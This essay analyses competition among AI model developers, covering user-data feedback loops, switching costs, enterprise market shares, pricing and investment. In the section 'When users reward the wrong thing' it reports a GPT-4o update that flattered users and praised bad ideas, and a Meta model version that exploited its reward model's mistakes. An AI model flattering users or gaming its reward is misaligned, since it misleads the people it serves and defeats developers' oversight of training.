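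In the January 2026 version of their paper, Allcott and colleagues report that asking people to choose a search engine barely helped Bing. But Google users who were paid to try Bing had a higher opinion of it afterwards, and many preferred to keep using it. In ProMarket, the economists write that 40% of the people who switched to Bing for the study stayed with it, and 44% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back. By those figures, about 18% of everyone who switched stayed because they forgot to switch back, and 22% stayed for other reasons.

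The weakest link in search therefore seems to be between better results and more users, because many people never compare search engines. This makes a data lead less useful to Google than the court's ratios suggest, but it also means rivals would gain less from being given the data. The evidence is limited, since the experiment covered desktop computers and much searching happens on phones. The effect of sharing data was also calculated from Microsoft's logs, because nobody had yet handed the data over.

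The remedy will not provide a clean test either, because the ban on exclusive contracts could also raise rivals' shares. The remedy may also change again on appeal. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government has asked an appeals court to stop Google from paying Apple and others a share of its advertising revenue. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

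Forced sharing can even hurt customers in Hagiu and Wright's model. Suppose, in the example above, that an entrant could learn everything in one year and its product is otherwise $2 better. Without sharing, it charges $8 less than cost for a year to win customers from the leader. If it expects to get the leader's data at the end of that year, it has no reason to take the loss, and the leader can charge $8 more than cost. Each customer ends up $8 worse off. This is a risk when the entrant is close to winning without help. Bing was far from winning, so this objection to sharing is weak for search. It would be stronger for AI models, where several well-funded firms are already selling at a loss.

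### Training on conversations

Human feedback helped turn language models into usable chatbots, but most of it did not come from customers. In the method OpenAI described in 2022, paid contractors compared pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to give each answer a score r so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The developer then trained the language model to produce answers that scored well. Many of the questions came from people trying OpenAI's models, but any firm with enough money could hire contractors and write its own questions.

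Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training on real conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta filtered users' conversations and paid annotators to compare different replies to the same messages. It trained reward models on these judgements, then used the reward models to train the next version. Eight versions came out after the public launch in July 2024. Meta tested each one for seven days against the version it would replace, usually giving each of the two a random tenth of traffic. Seven of the eight increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. The largest gains on these measures were 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

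So the third link can work, and a company can repeat the loop many times. But much of the improvement did not need a large public audience. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 7.5% in the seventh, all before the public launch, when internal testers and annotators gave the feedback. It was 5.8% in the eighth. Part of the later gain came from letting characters make pictures, which raised regular use by 1.7% when tested separately. Nie and colleagues did not compare a model trained on users' conversations with one trained on the same amount of purchased data. A competitor would need that comparison to decide whether it can do without users.

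The training also did little for general ability. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built on. This is not surprising, since Meta was training for enjoyable conversation, but it means that a feedback loop that improves one product may not help a developer at the frontier.

Old data lost value quickly. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of a model from the same starting point, one on users' recent messages and one on older ones. Active users used the first 10.6% more, by the paper's measure. The reward models also went out of date. One trained on judgements up to mid-November 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply in 62% of comparisons from late December, where guessing would give 50%. After training on the December judgements as well, it was right 74% of the time.

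An incumbent's archive of old conversations gives it very little protection from competitors, but whichever company has the users now keeps getting fresh data. Radsch (2026) argues similarly in *Layered Data Layered Power*, using the case of Google search, that market power comes increasingly from controlling how future data is generated and who can use it. But a newcomer with a few million active users would also get fresh data, so diminishing returns still limit the leader's advantage.

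### When users reward the wrong thing

More feedback can also make a model worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good and users who tried the update had seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

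Meta ran into related problems. Its users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so rewarding those votes would have encouraged flattery. Meta therefore used the votes only to help choose training examples. Even with the annotators' judgements as the main reward, the model's twelfth version learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model rated that version's replies to users' messages as better 70.7% of the time, which was unusually often, but active users used the characters 2.9% less. Afterwards Meta aimed to keep this rate near 60%.

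Goldstein and Salib cite OpenAI's failure as evidence that the benefit of new user data shrinks and probably turns negative beyond some point. The episode supports only the narrower conclusion that OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight. The same votes might have done no harm with a smaller weight. Search engines can learn from their users more easily, because a click usually indicates that a result looked relevant. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a contract is sound may approve of a wrong answer and not discover the mistake for months. A leader with more users would collect more votes, but they would not fix this problem.

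### Constructed tasks and records of real work

Goldstein and Salib argue mainly that the most important kind of training, reinforcement learning, no longer needs users, because a developer's own engineers can build the tasks and the scoring. DeepSeek's progress is consistent with this, since it matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months even though OpenAI had far more users to learn from.

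They concede that this may change as training spreads to work that a computer cannot easily simulate, such as an electrician's. A model has no hands, but it might learn the job by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. They doubt that this person would count as a user, though, because the developer might well be paying them.

Programming shows more clearly how customers' work could become training material again. A person who asks a coding agent to fix a fault leaves behind the three things a training environment needs: the original code, a description of the problem, and a way to check the result, such as the tests the customer ran or the version they kept. A developer could restore the original code, give a new model the same request and score its attempts. Engineers who invent tasks have to guess which ones are realistic and where the current model fails. A customer's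 task would be realistic because somebody needed it done, and the record would show where the model failed.

Simpler records already improve coding products. In September 2025 the maker of Cursor reported that it had retrained its edit-suggestion model on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. The feature was handling over 400 million requests a day. A rival with 1% of that traffic would still get over 4 million a day, so the example is stronger evidence that usage data helps than that a leader's extra data matters.

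When Cursor's customers use Claude or GPT through Cursor, Cursor sees which suggestions they accept, and the model's developer may not. Xu and colleagues argue that such records help a toolmaker adapt one family of models more cheaply, and that some of this work has to be redone for an unfamiliar model. This gives the toolmaker a reason to stay with the model's developer, but it doesn't improve the model. In an extension of their analysis, that reason is weaker when the toolmaker can reuse its experience after switching models.

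Records of real work are worth more to a leader when a follower would have to pay more for a substitute. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 realistic tasks, and specialists charge $500 to write and check each one. The total would be $50 million, less than 1% of the roughly $6.5 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026, so any serious follower could afford it. If the tasks were month-long projects that cost $50,000 each to build, the total would be $5 billion, and a leader that got them from its customers would have a real advantage. Programming tasks cost less to build because public code repositories hold millions of old bugs and their fixes. Much less public material of this kind exists for a law firm's negotiations or a bank's internal audits. Goldstein and Salib's claim is therefore convincing for mathematics and much of programming, but less so for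 long professional work that leaves few public records.

### What developers may train on

The customers with the most useful records have usually kept them out of training. Under their standard business terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on a customer's data unless the customer agrees. Businesses insist on this because their records can contain trade secrets and clients' information. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so by default it gets no training data from most of its sales.

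Individual users have less protection than business customers. OpenAI trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it began asking them whether to allow it. It keeps the data of those who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. The change also covers programmers who use Claude Code through a personal subscription, so Anthropic can learn from some real coding work without using its business customers' data.

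A developer can partly get around these limits by recording its own engineers' work, paying companies for permission to use their data, or offering discounts to customers who agree to share theirs. Large sales help with all three because they bring in money and willing partners. But contracts make the second link much weaker for AI models than for search engines, where nearly every query can feed back into the product.

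The market also suggests that the loop is weak. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures that Goldstein and Salib cite, and OpenAI has collected consumer conversations for longer than its main rivals. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue, and in November 2026 the two companies' best models were roughly equal. Differences in spending and skill could be hiding a benefit from user data, but the benefit can't be large enough to decide the race on its own.

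### Assistants that remember

Chatbots increasingly learn about individual users by keeping notes on their projects, preferences and earlier conversations. This does not require retraining the model. The developer can store a sentence such as "prefers short answers and works in hospital finance" and give it to the model at the start of each new chat. The notes improve that user's later chats but not anyone else's.

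In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) expects assistants' memory of their users to become the strongest form of customer lock-in so far. He argues that an assistant's value rises more than proportionally with how much it remembers, because memories can be combined, and that the market may end with one winner. His evidence is mainly his own experience of giving complex tasks to the assistant that had stored the most about him. He has no measurements and lists studies still to be done, such as comparing customer retention with and without memory.

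The claim that the value of memory grows faster than the number of facts remembered is doubtful. A hundred remembered facts can form 4,950 pairs, but very few pairs would help with any particular request. Hagiu and Wright's thermostat seems a better guide for simple preferences, since it learns most of what it needs quickly and faces plenty of competition. Memory should be worth more for long projects, where an assistant may remember months of decisions and the reasons for them.

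Even strong lock-in would not necessarily make the market leader very profitable. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the conditions for winning are the same whether a firm learns across users or from each user's own data, but the winner earns less in the second case. Customers foresee that they will become attached, and they have a strong alternative, so the winner has to offer them a better price. The model assumes that customers look further ahead than most people probably do when they sign up for a chatbot.

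The two kinds of learning together are more favourable to a leader. Suppose two free assistants are equally good today, and each improves for everyone as more people use it. If neither remembers its users, a person can pick either and switch later if the other pulls ahead. But once an assistant has learned about them, switching means starting again, so it makes sense to choose the one most other people are expected to choose. Hagiu and Wright think Google search probably benefits from this, although people can freely switch to Bing. For AI assistants, the effect occurs only if conversations improve the model for everyone, and the evidence for that is fairly weak at the frontier. Brcic would reduce lock-in by requiring companies to let people take what an assistant remembers about them to a rival. That should be easier for notes in ordinary language than for learning stored in a model's weights,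 because a rival's model can read the notes.

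## Whether customers stay, and what they pay

Customers may stay with a supplier because switching is hard or because they still prefer its product. Only the difficulty of switching gives the supplier an advantage that outlasts its lead in quality.

### How to tell lock-in from preference

A switching cost is what it costs a customer to change supplier. For a business that uses AI models, this might mean rewriting prompts, repeating tests and getting a new security approval. If a customer values two models at v_A and v_B a month, and supplier B charges p_B, supplier A can keep the customer at any price up to

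p_A = p_B + (v_A − v_B) + s

where s is the switching cost per month of expected benefit. The middle term is what the customer pays for a better product, and s is lock-in. If A falls behind, the middle term turns negative, and a customer who would choose B if switching were free but stays with A is locked in. Clear evidence of lock-in would therefore be a supplier that keeps its customers and its prices after it has fallen behind on the work those customers do. Steady sales while it is still the best choice could just be a preference.

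Short leads can make a modest switching cost matter more. A company that must spend $15,000 on testing to save $3,000 a month by changing models needs five months to recover its money. A typical lead between 2024 and 2026 lasted 11 weeks, so the company might expect its present supplier to catch up first and decide to stay. Multihoming, the use of several suppliers at once, makes switching costs matter less because a company that has already tested both models can move work between them immediately.

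### Businesses add suppliers more often than they drop them

Ramp (2026), which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts how many of its American customers pay each AI company. OpenAI was far ahead in January (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*), but Anthropic had passed it by April (Ramp, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, published in May). The June figures below are from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), and the October figures are from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, a newsletter by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026).

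| 2026 | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June (revised method) | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp changed its method and widened its sample to more than 70,000 firms between the second and third rows (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*), so the jump between them is not real growth. Okta, which manages employees' logins, puts the crossover in March.

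*OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. Ramp's counts support this only for September, when OpenAI gained 1.1 percentage points and Anthropic gained 0.2. Over the whole quarter, Anthropic gained slightly more than OpenAI.

Anthropic's rise did not require OpenAI's customers to leave. From January to April, Anthropic gained 14.9 points, while OpenAI lost 3.6 and the share of firms paying for any AI rose by 3.8. In net terms, those lost and new customers could account for only about half of Anthropic's gain. The other half probably came mostly from firms that added Anthropic to what they already had. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the firms that use either company use both. At April's shares, that means about two-thirds of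 Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. It also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, so some of those that "switched" must still have been paying OpenAI.

Older survey data in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) show the same habit. Only 11% of enterprise teams had changed model providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. A team that can get a better model from its current provider every few months has little reason to leave, so the 11% may not be evidence of lock-in.

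Counting firms also gives a company with one $20 subscription the same weight as a company that spends millions. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in Ramp's data. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, which can probably change models more easily than most businesses.

Spending changes much faster than the number of accounts. Among firms that use Ramp's tool for tracking token costs, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in the four weeks to October 23, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. But their shares of tokens changed by less than four percentage points. OpenAI's average price per token fell 42% and Anthropic's fell 16%, so much of the change in spending shares came from prices rather than from firms moving their work. Comparing single weeks can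 also mislead, since Kharazian found that spending on OpenAI grew slightly faster than spending on Anthropic over October as a whole.

Spending on OpenAI then fell 6.2% in November, while spending on Anthropic rose 5.5% (Kharazian, 2026, *Addressing myths on business AI spend*). Anthropic had retaken the lead in quality that month with Claude Fable 5.2, so the shift is consistent with firms sending work to whichever model is best. However, the data cover only one month, which included a holiday.

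### Menlo's market shares

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates shares of enterprise spending on model APIs in its report on business use of AI, *2026* (2026). The 2023 figures come from *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*.

| Share of enterprise model spending | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these results. Ramp's token data put the three companies in the same order, which makes the ranking more believable. The figures for Google are less certain. Google has only 1.9% of token spending in Ramp's data, but Ramp's counts probably miss many firms that get Gemini as part of Google's Workspace office software.

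A company can lose market share without losing customers. Google's share more than halved in a year, but Menlo Ventures estimates that total enterprise spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold. If spending on model APIs grew at that rate, Google's sales still more than doubled.

New suppliers can also still enter the market. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's firms paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 points in one month, and Kharazian expects it to make the market a three-way race. SpaceXAI had only about 2% of token spending, so most of those firms were probably still trying it out.

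### Contracts that customers can leave

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut back or leave at short notice, and the company is trying to change that. According to Kahn, it has been moving business customers towards multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter.

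Such contracts create lock-in even if changing models is technically easy. Take a company that promises to spend $1 million a year with Anthropic for three years. In the second year, a rival offers an equally good model for half the price. The company could get the same work done for $500,000, but it would still owe Anthropic the $1 million, so it stays. Usage up to the minimum adds nothing to its Anthropic bill, so a rival can't win that work by charging less.

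Anthropic has to offer discounts to get this lock-in, and a customer that expects prices to fall should demand a large discount. If most large customers signed, market shares would become a worse guide to which model they prefer.

### Developers switch quickly, but mostly within a family

On OpenRouter, developers can reach hundreds of models through one programming interface, so trying another model takes little more than changing the model name in their code. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses daily data on 249 OpenRouter models from January to April 2025 to examine what happened when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

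All three models gained users within weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but usage of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama did not obviously change. The Gemini models grew without an obvious loss for any other model. This suggests that developers do not see the models as interchangeable. But OpenRouter's daily traffic grew about fivefold in those months, which could hide a lot of switching. A model that grew by 10% when it would otherwise have grown by 50% has lost business, even though its usage did not fall.

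Fradkin also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular although it was more expensive than Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 per million input tokens, against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% without extended reasoning, against 72.9%). He could not tell whether Claude was better in ways the benchmark missed, had a stronger brand or worked better with particular coding tools, and only the last is clearly a switching cost.

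In December, a larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), combined OpenRouter data with records of firms that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February.

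The evidence on multihoming differs by who chooses the model. Fradkin found that four popular apps, two for programming and two for chat, each used a mix of models. But an app's traffic combines the choices of many people, each of whom might use only one model. In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% in two years, but most of those firms put more than 90% of their usage on a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. But nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so the records are weak evidence of how firms divide their work between suppliers. Ramp's 52% is better evidence that firms pay both leading companies, though it does not show how they split their spending.

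Developers also respond less to price than the monopoly argument assumes. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and Demirer and colleagues used daily differences in their prices to estimate the effect on usage. A host that cut its price by 10% would gain only a little more than 10% in usage, so its revenue would barely change. In the price war that the monopoly argument describes, it would gain nearly all the customers. The estimate covers short-run changes, and hosts differ in speed and reliability, but it helps explain why a low price isn't enough to capture the whole market.

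*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, similarly found that price alone explained little about usage. It argues that users stay with the first model that solves a real problem for them, because they build their work around it. This would be a first-mover advantage only if users stayed after a better model arrived.

Customers outside OpenRouter probably switch models more slowly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's buyers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Its data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which take longer to replace a model once they have tested it inside their own systems.

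### Consumers and the default

Many consumers choose an app rather than a model, and the app's developer usually changes the default model when a new version comes out. Most pay nothing, so a rival can't attract them with a lower price.

ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites has nonetheless fallen, from about 87% in January 2025 to about 65% a year later, according to the web-traffic firm Similarweb. Gemini's share rose from about 6% to more than 20% over the same period. These figures leave out phone apps and AI answers inside search engines. ChatGPT's audience was still growing, so its falling share does not mean that people were leaving it.

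Gemini had improved, and was briefly the top model in late 2025. But Google also puts Gemini on Android phones, in its Chrome browser and on its search page, where people come across it without looking for a chatbot. Website shares don't distinguish the effect of better quality from that of being the default. If chatbot users have the same inertia as the search users who forgot to switch back from Bing, it would help ChatGPT keep its existing users and help Google gain users among people who have never picked a chatbot.

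Bundling works similarly in offices. As Ramp points out in *How did Anthropic do it?*, Google already sells to most businesses. A firm that uses Gemini because it comes with Workspace is tied to Workspace's email and documents, and might not notice if Google replaced Gemini with another company's model.

### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Any switching costs have not kept old capabilities expensive. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model at GPT-4's level fell about a thousandfold in two years, halving every 2.4 months on average.

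Comparing prices by test scores may exaggerate how fast they fall, because the cheapest model that matches GPT-4's scores may be worse at ordinary work. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives a fall of about 90% in the first 16 months, or a halving about every five months. Even so, a developer that stopped improving its model would soon be able to charge little for it.

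As prices fell during 2025, customers bought better models instead of spending less per token. The average price on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens, and Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Weighted by usage, the prices of closed models changed in only 0.9% of weeks after launch, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models.

That stability ended in 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the average price firms paid in September at $0.68 per million tokens, 41% below the March peak. The fall came partly from price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably partly from firms making cheaper models their default. In October, Anthropic cut prices by 90% with its small model Haiku 5.5 to match OpenAI's Luna (Rike and Buchanan, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, 2026). At the cheap end of the market, this looks much like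 the price war the monopoly argument predicts.

### What the newest models can charge

Early sales of Claude Fable 5 gave some indication of how much more businesses would pay for the best model. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first month, it made up only 6% of the tokens that firms bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp concluded that Fable 5 had reached the limit of what firms would pay.

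That conclusion was probably too strong. Kitson reports that Anthropic also kept Fable users' data for 30 days, which put some customers off. By October, the most capable models of the two companies (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending, slightly more than in September. Firms also seem to buy more of these models as they gain experience. Kharazian found that models priced above $15 per million output tokens made up 25% of a firm's AI spending after its first month and 64% by its 21st. But only early adopters have reached a 21st month, and they may have wanted better models from the start.

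A price premium can survive for difficult work while disappearing elsewhere. In a model of AI pricing from the Toulouse School of Economics, a cheap open-weight rival takes the customers who gain least from AI, while those who gain most stay with the premium product. The closed developer's best response is to cut prices for customers in the middle. The 2026 market fits this fairly well. Developers have cut prices steeply on small models, and most spending still goes to the strongest ones.

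### Open-weight models get the tokens but not the money

Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models have 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If so, closed models cost about 5.6 times as much per unit of use. On OpenRouter, open models had about 71% of tokens and 28% of spending in October, judging by the price ratio and spending share that the blogger Nicolas calculated.

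Developers who use OpenRouter switched models quickly. Closed models still had roughly 80% of the platform's tokens in mid-2025, but models from the four leading American AI companies had only 23% in July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Total usage of those four companies' models kept rising, so here too open models grew without shrinking the leaders' business.

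Few ordinary firms have started using open or Chinese models. Ramp uses platforms that host many models as a rough indicator of this use, and found that 5.8% of firms that spent money on AI used one in June. Of these, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, and the median firm among them spent $248 per employee that month, 23 times the median for all firms that pay for AI. They seem to be heavy users that give some tasks to a cheaper model.

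Open models can lower prices even for customers who never use them. Suppose an open model costs $1 per task, and a closed one saves the customer $3 of checking and repairs. The closed model's developer can charge up to $4. If the next open model costs the same but needs less checking, so that the saving falls to $1, that maximum falls to $2, even if nobody switches. Kharazian puts open models at only 1% of business spending, not counting firms that run the models themselves. But he compares them to low-cost airlines, which hold down fares for far more passengers than they carry.

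A November 20 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as users of Chinese models (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs consider the models a security risk, warn that removing them later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work.

If the chairs are right about the years, these companies face a high switching cost, but that cost gives the Chinese developers little power over prices. A company that has built its software around Qwen can run the weights itself or buy the same model from another host. Alibaba could charge that company more only for a future version whose weights Alibaba didn't release.

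## What rivals' investment shows

If investors believed that one developer had already won the market, its rivals would struggle to raise money. Instead, they raised and spent more than ever in 2026. This may mean the market has room for several developers, but companies might also spend this much if they were competing for a monopoly.

### Who is paying

Four technology companies pay for much of the new data-centre construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their forecasts of capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting buildings and equipment.

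| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | more than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. The spending is straining even their finances. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

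Much of this money is a bet that somebody will need the computing power, rather than an attempt to build the best model. Amazon and Microsoft account for more than half of the total, yet Pejic notes that both rely heavily on other developers' models. Amazon's figure also covers more than data centres, since only about two-thirds of its third-quarter spending was for its cloud business.

The developers raise money from investors. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, in an offering worth $81 billion. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of that. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven of its suppliers. Pejic's figure of $107 billion is the sum of the two sales, and about $105 billion of it went to Anthropic before fees. According to Parekh, Anthropic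 had raised $141 billion by the end of June, so the total is now roughly $246 billion.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round announced in February and expanded in March. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists the three largest investors as Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion) and the Japanese investment company SoftBank ($30 billion). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that up to $9 billion more could follow.

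These sums overlap with the capital spending in the table. Anthropic uses much of what it raises to rent computing from companies such as Google and Amazon, so adding the two would count some data centres twice.

### Who has reached the front, and who has stayed

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google had fallen well behind the other two by August 2026. All three were training large language models before ChatGPT came out.

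Of the four best-known developers that started in 2023, three came close to the front at some point:

| Developer | Closest approach to the front | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Top of Chatbot Arena with Grok 3 in February 2025 | About six months behind in August |
| DeepSeek | Roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science in January 2025 | Behind newer open models from Moonshot and Z.ai |
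| Moonshot AI | Third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 | Slightly ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google in August |
| Mistral | Released a leading open model in December 2023 | Far behind the leading American developers |

Moonshot's success was brief. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 came out and took first place on the same index.

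Mistral has successfully entered the market for AI models and survived, though it has not entered the market for the best ones. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. That amount is about 3% of what Anthropic raised in November. Technologist's *KI-Hoffnung Mistral sichert sich Rekordfinanzierung* (2026) reports that Mistral works with more than 125 large companies and presents itself as the European alternative, with open weights and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

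Newer American laboratories have raised money more easily than they have kept people. Former OpenAI leaders founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and both companies raised billions of dollars before they had a product. Each lost a co-founder to a larger rival within about a year. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta, and Barret Zoph went from Thinking Machines Lab back to OpenAI.

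SpaceXAI is the clearest case of a well-funded company falling back. The division spent $16.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its revenue of $7.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). A month later, Elon Musk told employees that SpaceX was falling behind in AI and that the money earned per chip mattered most, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Faisal's *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026). Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once its full order arrives in December, and Google pays about $800 million a month. Musk has also sidelined projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026).

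SpaceXAI and Meta fit poorly with Pejic's claim that cash often translates directly into model quality. Each spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, yet in August each was about six months behind. A developer probably needs that much money to lead, but it has not been enough for these two companies.

### Spending for a single prize

Economists use the all-pay contest to describe competitions in which losers don't get their money back. Each of n identical firms chooses how much to spend, the one that spends most wins a prize worth V, and all of them pay. No firm can afford to be predictable, because a rival could beat it by spending slightly more. Let F(x) be the probability that a given rival spends less than x. A firm that spends x then has an expected profit of

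V × F(x)^(n−1) − x

A firm that spends almost nothing almost never wins, so its expected profit is about zero. In equilibrium every other amount it might choose has to be equally good, so the expression equals zero throughout, which gives

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1))

Each firm then spends V/n on average, so total spending averages V however many firms compete. For a monopoly worth $600 billion, two firms would spend an average of $300 billion each, and six would spend an average of $100 billion each. Investors as a group would gain nothing on average, although one firm would end up with the monopoly.

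So neither the number of rivals nor how much they invest shows that the market has room for several firms. In the earlier three-firm example from Sutton's model, each firm spends $20 billion a year on quality and earns it back. An outsider couldn't tell that market from an all-pay contest by looking only at the budgets.

Firms spend less in total when they are unequally matched. Suppose two firms compete for the $600 billion, and one has to spend $2 to achieve what the other achieves with $1. The weaker firm stays out half the time, and total spending falls to $300 billion on average. If developers are competing for a single prize, record spending suggests that they still consider themselves fairly evenly matched, and some should give up once a clear leader emerges. Musk's decision to favour rentals fits this prediction. Meta's decision to raise the lower end of its spending forecast while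 it was months behind does not, though Meta can also use AI in its existing products.

In practice, losing firms also keep equipment that still has value. According to Fitzgerald, Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, and SpaceX can rent its chips to the firms that are beating it. If a losing firm could recover 60% of its spending this way, only 40 cents of each dollar would be at risk, and a $600 billion prize could justify $1.5 trillion of total spending. Recovery would be much harder if several firms lost at once and all tried to rent out their chips.

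### How to tell the two explanations apart

Profits would be good evidence, but that evidence will take years to gather. If two or three developers covered the costs of both research and serving for several years in a row, the single-prize explanation would be wrong. Anthropic has been close to breaking even for only two or three quarters, and OpenAI is still far from it. What happens after a firm drops out would also be useful evidence. If customers and investors turned to a new developer, entry would still be possible, but if the remaining developers raised their prices and nobody replaced the firm that left, the market would look much more like a monopoly.

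Valuations provide a quicker test. If there is one prize, each developer is worth roughly its chance of winning times the value of the prize, so one developer's gain is another's loss. With Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and ignoring everyone else, the prize would be worth $2.75 trillion and Anthropic would have a 55% chance of winning it. News that raised that chance to 70% should cut OpenAI's value to about $0.8 trillion. If the market has room for both, OpenAI should lose much less.

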